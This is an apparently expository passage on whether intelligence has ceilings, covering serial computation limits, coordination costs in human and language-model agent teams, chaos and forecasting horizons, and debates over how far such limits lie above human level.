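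Eight chips that share the parameters could read them eight times as fast, but they also have to exchange results within every layer. If each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for training, then a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token. That would limit it to about 550 tokens a second, however many chips it used. Cerebras gets past both the memory and communication limits by building chips the size of a dinner plate, with fast memory next to the processors. Liu and colleagues cite this design as an example of the hardware needed for serial problems. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) reports that training a step-by-step model on ordinary chips is close to the worst case, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

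Software can also produce several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in parallel and keeps those before the first mistake. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, the large model advances by an average of up to five tokens per pass. Diffusion language models can fill in several blanks in one pass, but as *PIG* (2026) explains, the model then predicts each token without accounting for the others chosen in that pass. Both methods work best where the next tokens are easy to predict, and save little time where each token depends on a difficult calculation just before it.

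Even 100 tokens a second is fast by human standards. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need about three and a half days without a break to say a million tokens. Brains also carry out few steps in sequence over short periods. Recognising a face in half a second takes a chain of at most about 500 neural steps, at a millisecond each.

### When a chain can be shortened

Serial depth limits how soon an answer arrives. Given enough time, a slow machine can complete the same chain of steps as a fast one and get the same result. Long chains need reliable steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, a chain of a million steps has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A system can check its work along the way, but this takes more time.

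Some chains of steps that look unavoidable can also be made much shorter. For example, a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next can be shortened by putting a helper at every possible hiding place. Each helper reads the local clue and asks the helper at the place it names where the next clue leads, so everyone learns the location two clues ahead. In the next round, each helper asks the one at that location and learns the location four clues ahead. After 20 rounds, the helper at the start knows the location over a million clues ahead. Krötzsch describes a similar method for finding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

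The method fails for Rule 110 because it needs a helper for every possible hiding place. A row of 300 cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, and each would need its own helper. A shortcut is practical only if the combined effect of many steps has a short description. The sum of a thousand numbers is one number, and a thousand shuffles have the same effect as one shuffle. Nobody knows such a short description for a thousand collisions among five balls.

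A thinker can often avoid such chains by asking an easier question. Liu and colleagues give the example of a room full of air. Predicting every particle's position ten seconds from now would require following a huge number of collisions in order, but physicists can calculate the temperature and pressure without following any particles. Liu and colleagues also accept that many real cases of a serial problem may be easy to parallelise, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

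Learning can also shorten chains. Once a model has stored the answer to a common calculation in its parameters, it doesn't have to repeat the steps that first produced it. This works only for results that someone has already found and that are worth storing. A new problem with no shortcut still takes as many steps as its longest chain, so a more intelligent system can finish it sooner only by taking each step faster.

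## The cost of coordinating many agents

Many workers can share any job that doesn't form a single chain, so a limit on each mind need not limit what a group can do. No single person could design an airliner, but a company can. The group does have to divide the work, communicate and merge the results, and the time and effort this takes is its coordination cost. The argument that groups have a ceiling too has four premises:

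1. Every mind has a limited capability on its own.
2. Minds can combine their abilities only by coordinating.
3. The coordination cost per member rises with the size of the group.
4. Beyond some size, each new member costs the group more than they contribute.

If all four are true, the group's output has a maximum. That maximum would be a ceiling on collective intelligence only if no better way of organising the group could raise it.

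### Channels and hierarchies

In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible channels is n(n − 1)/2. Ten people have 45 channels and a thousand have 499,500. If every pair needed to talk for one minute a day, each person would spend 9 minutes a day talking in the group of ten and more than 16 hours in the group of a thousand.

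A hierarchy removes most of these channels. Suppose a director has ten division heads, each head has ten team leaders, and each leader has ten workers. That makes 1,111 people. Everyone except the director needs one channel to their boss, so the organisation can run on 1,110 channels instead of 616,605. A group ten times as large would need only one more layer.

Passing information through a hierarchy delays it and loses detail. A worker's question to someone in another division has to go through five people, up to the director and down again, so it takes five days to arrive if each person takes a day to pass it on. If every worker writes a one-page report and every manager condenses ten pages into one, the director sees ten pages out of a thousand. Managers may leave out two facts that would be valuable together because neither looks important alone.

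### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he called an outrageous oversimplification. Added people can slow a project because they need training from people who would otherwise be working, the manager has to divide the work again, and the number of communication channels grows.

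Suppose ten programmers have five weeks of work left and their manager hires five more. Training takes four weeks, and each newcomer takes up half of one programmer's time. During those four weeks the team does 30 person-weeks of work instead of 40. Fifteen people then need another 1.3 weeks to do the remaining 20 person-weeks, so the project finishes about two days later than it would have without the newcomers. If there had been ten weeks of work left, the same newcomers would have saved more than a week. Brooks's law is mainly about hiring too late, and it doesn't show that small teams are always better.

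### The Universal Scalability Law

In 1993 Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, proposed a formula for output that can rise and then fall as a group grows:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

C(N) is the output of N workers divided by the output of one. The number α measures how much workers wait for something only one can use at a time, such as a shared machine or a manager's approval, and β measures how much output is lost to keeping each worker consistent with every other. When β = 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, in which output levels off but never falls.

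With α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, the results are:

| Workers | Output | Output if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 97 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 19.6 |

Output peaks at √((1 − α)/β) workers, which is about 97 here. A thousand workers get slightly less done than ten.

Better methods of coordination would lower α, β or both:

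| α | β | Best group size | Output at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 97 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 975 | 19 |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 0.000001 | 997 | 143 |

Reducing the overhead of pairwise coordination a hundredfold raises the best group size tenfold but increases output by only a third, because workers still have to wait for one another. Cutting the waiting to a tenth nearly triples output with almost the same number of workers. The best group size is therefore a poor measure of how much a group can produce.

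The formula describes a pattern and doesn't prove that a peak must exist. Engineers estimate α and β from measurements at a few sizes, and both can change as a group grows. The last term also assumes that everyone has to stay consistent with everyone else, a requirement that a hierarchy avoids.

### Reaching agreement

Computer scientists have proved that some kinds of coordination require a minimum number of rounds of messages. In the consensus problem, a group of computers must all settle on the same value even though some of them may crash. A method that survives up to f crashes needs f + 1 rounds in the worst case. A computer can crash halfway through sending its messages, so only some of the others receive its last message. This can happen in every round with a crash, but with at most f crashes, at least one of the f + 1 rounds has none.

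A group of computers that must survive ten crashes needs 11 rounds of messages, whether it has a thousand members or a million. But the number of messages grows with the group. If every computer writes to every other, a thousand of them send 999,000 messages in each round. Engineers usually avoid this by choosing one computer as leader, which proposes a value and needs replies from only a majority.

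These round counts assume that messages arrive by a known deadline. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that without such a deadline, no deterministic method can guarantee agreement if even one computer might crash, because the others can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Real systems work around this by using time limits or random choices, and long delays are rare.

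When its network is cut, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability, as Eric Brewer suggested in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002. Suppose two data centres sell seats on the same flight, the link between them fails, and a customer at each one asks for the last seat. If both data centres keep selling, they may sell the seat twice, which would make their records inconsistent. To guarantee that the seat is sold only once, at least one data centre has to turn its customer away, which makes the service unavailable to that customer.

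These theorems matter most for groups that must act as a single unit. If two halves of a research group lost contact, both could keep working and compare notes later, though they would duplicate some work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that many of the advantages and difficulties of distributed computing also appear in teams of language models.

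### When teams of language models help

The most systematic test so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent in their study is a language model that takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and then chooses its next action. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
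- **Centralised.** A coordinating agent divides the task and checks the results.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator directs the agents, who also exchange messages directly.

The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations in all. Each combination had the same instructions, tools and computing budget. The table shows the change in success rate compared with a single agent.

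| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the effect depended on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the material and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The extra messages used computing that the agents needed for planning.

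Doubling the number of agents roughly triples the total number of turns the team takes, according to a curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their averages. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

The same study also found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent. Checking by a coordinator seems to help, but the difference in failure rates is far smaller than the difference in error amplification.

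Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop being useful once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). If the threshold held generally, better models would gradually make teams pointless, but the evidence for an exact threshold is weak. A single agent succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, and debating teams still did better. The statistical effect behind the threshold was also not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they tested.

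A bigger limitation is the budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. Agents in a team had to share it, so the study mostly shows whether it is worth dividing a small budget among several agents. A company with a valuable problem can give every agent a full budget.

Other experiments have found losses from coordination. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of copies of one model and found that performance doesn't rise steadily as copies are added. They attribute the losses to coordination and not just to longer texts. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job.

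Larger teams can get more done while wasting more effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that were told to help one another and lost nothing by doing so. Going from 10 agents to 20 increased the number of completed tasks for most models, but a measure of how efficiently the agents handled requests and submitted finished work fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though teams of that size don't necessarily build the best software. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents and concluded that coordination among 50 or more was largely beyond the models of the time.

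### A better way to share results

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, suspected that the problem was how agents communicated. In a debate, every agent reads what all the others have written, so each agent has more to read as the team grows. Their system, ScaleMAS, works more like the web. Agents publish short messages in a shared store and cite the earlier messages they used. A search favours messages that other agents have cited and returns only a fixed number, so it takes no more reading in a large team than in a small one.

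Both methods used the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a test of finding scattered information. Going from 2 debating agents to 16 raised token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. ScaleMAS's accuracy rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with 16. Part of its advantage came from the store itself, which helped even an agent working alone. When Qi and colleagues gave each of four agents a private store instead of a shared one, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 46.8%.

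They then tried teams of up to 128 agents on two tasks. One was to find pairs of contradictory passages in software manuals. ScaleMAS improved with every doubling of team size and found 50.9% of the contradictions with 128 agents, whereas debating teams never found more than 7%. The researchers designed this task to reward combining information, and its scoring doesn't penalise false reports, which may favour large teams, though the debating teams did poorly under the same conditions.

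The other task was to prove theorems. ScaleMAS made most of its gains by 16 agents and then levelled off just below 60%, while debating teams did best with 32 agents and got worse with more. Better communication prevented the decline, but beyond 16 agents, adding copies of the same model still didn't prove many more theorems.

### Advantages of identical copies

AI groups may have lower coordination costs than human groups for reasons besides better message systems. A new copy of a model doesn't need weeks of training from its colleagues, which removes much of the delay behind Brooks's law. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can also stop a copy when it has no work and restart it later from the same state.

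Identical copies can share learning as well as conclusions by averaging the parameter updates each has computed, as chips already do in a training run. Griffiths observes that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that could pass its data to another copy of itself.

High bandwidth would also allow flatter hierarchies. A director who reads 250 words a minute needs over 33 hours to read a 500-word report from each of a thousand workers. A language model with room for a million tokens can take in all the reports at once, without layers of managers to condense them. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could almost literally talk to every employee. But models become less accurate on very long texts, and a million reports would still need some condensing. Copies on different continents would also have to wait for signals to travel between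 them.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether central control would always be best. Specialised AI agents could instead trade with one another, using prices and auctions to divide up the work. The researchers also expect coordination costs to grow with the size of any group on a fixed budget. Specialisation might free up resources for a larger group, which could then specialise further. But they note that today's AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel and are often only superficially specialised.

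### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but the similarity also makes them worse at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose each copy is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. If 101 copies made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If they all failed on the same questions, the vote would be right 60% of the time, no matter how many copies voted.

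Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this using a formula from survey statistics. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents provide as much independent evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

agents would. With ρ = 0.1, ten agents count as 5.3, a hundred count as 9.2 and a thousand count as 9.9. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, or ten. If the correlation falls as the group grows, this ceiling can disappear.

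In one experiment, up to 30 agents answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent ones. On mathematical problems with open answers, the equivalent was about 1.8 independent agents with debate and 6 without it. Agents that saw only their own earlier answer, or answers to unrelated questions, improved nearly as much as the debaters, so most of the benefit of debate came from answering again.

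Low variety is not always a fault, because agents that always gave the right answer would also agree completely, and the formula would count them as one. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, and found a ceiling in that measure too. Their models were mostly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Of the remedies they tested, only mixing models from different developers removed the ceiling. But mixing can lower performance if some of the models are weaker. In Kim and colleagues' web-search tests, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher.

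Shared mistakes matter less when a reliable test can identify a right answer. Agents proving a theorem don't need a majority to agree, because a proof checker can confirm the one correct proof among a thousand attempts. Even then, adding copies of an agent helps little with a problem that every copy fails in the same way.

### A ceiling or a best group size

The first three premises of the argument are plausible, though a shared store weakens the third by limiting how much each agent must read. The fourth is true of particular methods and tasks, and the best group size it implies depends on both. Teams whose agents debated proved fewer theorems when they had more than 32 agents, while teams using the same model with a shared store didn't get noticeably worse up to 128. Writing, accounting and telephones have similarly raised the best group size for people, and now allow some companies to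 employ more than a million.

A group also doesn't have to put all its members on one project. If 97 people are best for a project, a manager with 970 can run ten projects of that size at once and get ten times as much done. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends weighing the benefit of adding an agent against its cost, much as economists do for firms. A group that followed this rule would stop growing, or split, before its output fell.

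Coordination therefore limits how much a group gains from extra members more than it limits how capable any group could be. Better methods can help more when a task can be divided into more parts. The software manuals contained many contradictions that agents could look for separately, and even 128 agents were not too many. A short *Minecraft* plan has few parts to divide among agents, so its best group size may remain one.

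## Unpredictability, experiments and tasks with a best possible score

No group of agents can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, however well its members coordinate. More members, knowledge or computing power would not help, because the limit is in the task. Weather forecasting, persuasion and medical research may have limits of this kind too.

### Chaos and prediction horizons

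A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is ε, then after time t it has grown to about

error = ε × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The error doubles every 0.693/λ units of time. Once it is as large as the differences the forecaster wanted to predict, the forecast is useless, and this point is the prediction horizon. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays the horizon by only about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

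Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If the disks are 2.5 cm wide, someone who knows the position to within a millimetre can predict about 2 bounces, and someone who knows it to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about 6. Even an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

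### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a chaotic model with three equations. A forecaster could predict it as far ahead as they liked by measuring its starting state precisely enough. In 1969 he proposed that the atmosphere is less predictable than this model, because it contains movements of many sizes and errors grow faster in the smaller ones.

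Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and, with perfect observations, can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller movements. But if errors in those movements grow twice as fast, the change adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

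7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would give no more than 14 days. Palmer notes that nobody has proved the equations of fluid flow really have such a limit.

The two-week figure is also less exact than this sum suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They cite later simulations that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

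AI models trained on about 40 years of weather records now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. An earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records proved too pessimistic. It assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today, but neural networks make much better use of the data.

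Vonich and Hakim went further and seemed to break the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, on weather that had already happened:

1. Run a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere.
2. Compare it with what the weather actually did.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and make them.
4. Repeat, gradually extending the forecast.

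Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In 61 cases fitted over a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

A real forecaster couldn't make these adjustments, because they depend on knowing the outcome. The adjusted starting states also helped much less in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time to use them.

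Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another reason for caution. Physics-based models rapidly amplified tiny changes to the starting state, as Lorenz expected, but AI models did not. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version amplified tiny errors much faster and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

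Part of that drop may come from the model's mistakes, which build up over 24 times as many steps. But the team saw the same pattern in a small artificial system whose true behaviour they knew. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data. AI models thus seem to forecast large-scale weather well partly because they never learn the small-scale movements that amplify errors. GraphCast also learnt from coarse data, so its month-long fits are weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

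### The argument that superintelligence is not omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Some of the systems that people care about are chaotic.
2. Nobody can measure a starting state perfectly, if only because of quantum uncertainty.
3. No mind, however intelligent, can therefore make reliable long-range predictions about these systems.
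4. Intelligence is much less useful without good predictions to plan with.

They don't claim that this covers everything, and they expect that many tasks leave plenty of room to do better than humans. They also accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can stay predictable. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records show how often it rains there in that month. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably.

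The human brain may be chaotic. According to Heninger and Johnson, single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour. If it does, even a superintelligence might be unable to control a person precisely for long.

The first three steps are sound for systems known to be chaotic, but the fourth is doubtful. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would also show that humans can't achieve much by planning. To put the ceiling near the human level, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world.

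Pinball itself is a good counterexample. Heninger acknowledges that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it safely, so they mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table. A reviewer of *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong quotes Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

### Steering what nobody can predict

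Frequent correction can keep an unstable system under control without a long forecast. Suppose a vehicle is 1 millimetre off course and the deviation doubles every second. Without correction, it would be over a kilometre off course after 20 seconds. If a controller measures the deviation every second to within a millimetre and corrects it, the vehicle never strays much more than 2 millimetres off course, however long it travels.

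Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to do something similar with the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, recalled a talk in which von Neumann proposed to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Dyson thought this was a mistake. In a 1985 lecture quoted in Dubé and Després's *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, he said that small disturbances to a chaotic system lead only to other chaotic motions.

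Five years later Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to control chaos. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many unstable repeating motions. Their method waits until the system comes near a chosen motion, then holds it there with tiny, repeated corrections. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that this works because the system is chaotic. Corrections that small would barely change a stable system.

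A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The systems that confine the hot gas in experimental fusion reactors aren't very clever, but they react quickly enough to control it.

Nobody has yet steered a storm this way. Project Stormfury, an American programme that began in the 1960s, dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them but never showed that this worked. Japan has a research programme to reduce the intensity of heavy rainfall by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting extreme weather with small, well-timed pushes, which it calls "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". The tests used a highly simplified model, and according to the paper,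 calculating the best push in a full model of the atmosphere isn't practical. For now, governments can reduce storm damage more reliably by ending subsidies for houses on exposed coasts.

Chaos therefore limits the benefit of extra intelligence more clearly than it limits what anyone can achieve. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, notes that doing a chaotic task as well as possible may still take great skill.

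### Predicting people

For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well.

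Such results could mean that lives depend heavily on chance, or that the data left out important factors. One of the LessWrong commenters makes the same distinction with a coin toss, which is random to most people but not to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and found both problems. Events after the data were collected had changed some children's lives, and other children's lives depended on circumstances that no survey question covered.

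Better data can help with the second problem. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model chose the person's own answer 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 81% of the time, so 81% is a more realistic ceiling for this test than 100%. But survey answers are much easier to predict than an eviction six years away.

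### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the ceiling at some important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the best anyone can know is that an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. No forecaster can expect to score below 0.21 on such questions, so even a clear improvement in judgement changes the score only slightly.

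In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still beat the best language model on its ForecastBench test. After an adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. A system from the start-up Mantic had already finished eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament for human forecasters. These results are too old to show who leads now, and they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction would fail only if AI pulled clearly ahead.

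The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

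The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed in human-length messages. People may therefore be near the ceiling for what a persuader can do with a few sentences a minute, but an AI doesn't have to work at that pace. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, though, so the experiments don't test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

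### Games with a best possible result

In some games the ceiling is known exactly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers (draughts), after running dozens of computers on it over 18 years. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw, as in noughts and crosses. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof didn't have to examine them all, because a player needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

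The best human checkers players were close to perfect play. When the champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. But solving a game determines only what happens against a perfect opponent. If two programs never lose, one may still beat more people than the other by steering them into positions where they tend to make mistakes.

In other contests one side starts so far ahead that the other loses however well it plays. A chess player with a king and queen against a lone king can always force checkmate within ten moves if it is their turn, and a beginner can learn how. A LessWrong commenter argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. By analogy, an AI without the necessary information and equipment couldn't defeat humanity by thinking alone.

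Another commenter replies that an AI would only have to beat people, not the laws of physics, and that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can. The weaker side may also be able to break the rules. Someone who badly wanted a high pinball score could open the machine and reprogram it, or pay a professional to play.

### Experiments that run in real time

Biology is hard to reprogram, and researchers who don't know how it works have to experiment. Genewein and colleagues point out that an experiment takes as long as the process it studies, unless researchers can simulate the system precisely enough. They list organisms, economies and societies among the systems that are hard to simulate this way.

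Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine about 11 months later, after a trial with 30,000 people. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time.

A larger trial can finish sooner. If researchers need to see 200 heart attacks to judge a drug, and 2% of patients have one each year, a trial with 10,000 patients takes a year and one with 20,000 takes six months. But if a side effect takes five years to appear, adding patients won't reveal it any sooner.

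Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of waiting for the final outcome, but the sign may be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

Simulation replaces experiments best where scientists already understand the system, because a simulator can't reveal the effect of a mechanism that nobody has discovered. In 2008 US regulators accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers could build it because they had already measured how real patients' bodies handle sugar and insulin. Developers still had to test the software on people.

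A more intelligent researcher could also get by with fewer experiments. Testing a million hypotheses one at a time could take a million experiments, but 20 would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses. But if each experiment takes a year and its design depends on the previous result, those 20 experiments still take 20 years.

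## How far the ceilings lie above humans and present AI

A limit matters to the future of AI only if some system will come near it, and board games show how hard it is to judge how far away a limit is before reaching it. The best checkers players were close to perfect play before computers overtook them. People had studied chess at least as hard but turned out to be far from perfect play. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, and the best programs now have ratings of about 3,600. People and programs rarely play each other, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 700 points corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1. Human intelligence in general could be close to its limit, as in checkers, or far below it, as in chess.

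### The case for a near ceiling

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons was that complex systems can have limits of their own, in addition to those set by physics. Among primates, for example, species with larger brains live in larger groups, and the trend suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships, a limit known as Dunbar's number. Walsh saw no reason to think people are close to a similar limit on intelligence, but little reason to think it must be far above them.

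Walsh's example doesn't favour a low ceiling, since Dunbar's number rises with brain size. He also argued that reaching the human level wouldn't in itself set off runaway growth. He expected AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special, just as Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe and Darwin showed that people are close relatives of apes. But this argument counts against a low ceiling, because if the human level is nothing special, it would be a coincidence for a limit on all possible minds to lie just above it.

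Yampolskiy replied that physical limits on intelligence definitely exist but may be too far away to have any practical effect. He and Walsh also disagreed about diminishing returns. Suppose a system's first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Walsh pointed out that such a system could improve forever without reaching double its original level. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in

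1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

This sum grows very slowly, though. It takes over 12,000 terms to reach 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to reach 100, so a system that improved this way would have no ceiling in theory but would seem stuck in practice. Neither series comes from data about AI, so the exchange shows only that diminishing returns can occur with or without a ceiling.

Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gave a more definite height in the forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*. He thinks the upper limit for AI is probably a very, very intelligent person who somehow keeps all of human knowledge in their head. He gives five reasons:

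- **Computing power.** Chips are improving more slowly than they used to.
- **Algorithms.** The largest gains tend to come early. Programmers went from a slow sorting method to a very fast one between 1956 and 1959, and have made only small improvements since.
- **Data.** Developers already train on much of what people have written, and recordings of daily life would add little.
- **Scientific progress.** New knowledge needs experiments, which take time and are getting harder.
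- **Predictability.** Plans lose their value quickly in a world that nobody can forecast.

To illustrate the need for data, he imagines someone with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest and becomes very good at identifying plants but doesn't suddenly discover quantum physics. One reader of the essay pointed out that humanity did get from identifying plants to quantum physics, in small steps over many generations. The example therefore supports a limit on how fast a mind can gather knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge stops growing at the level people have reached.

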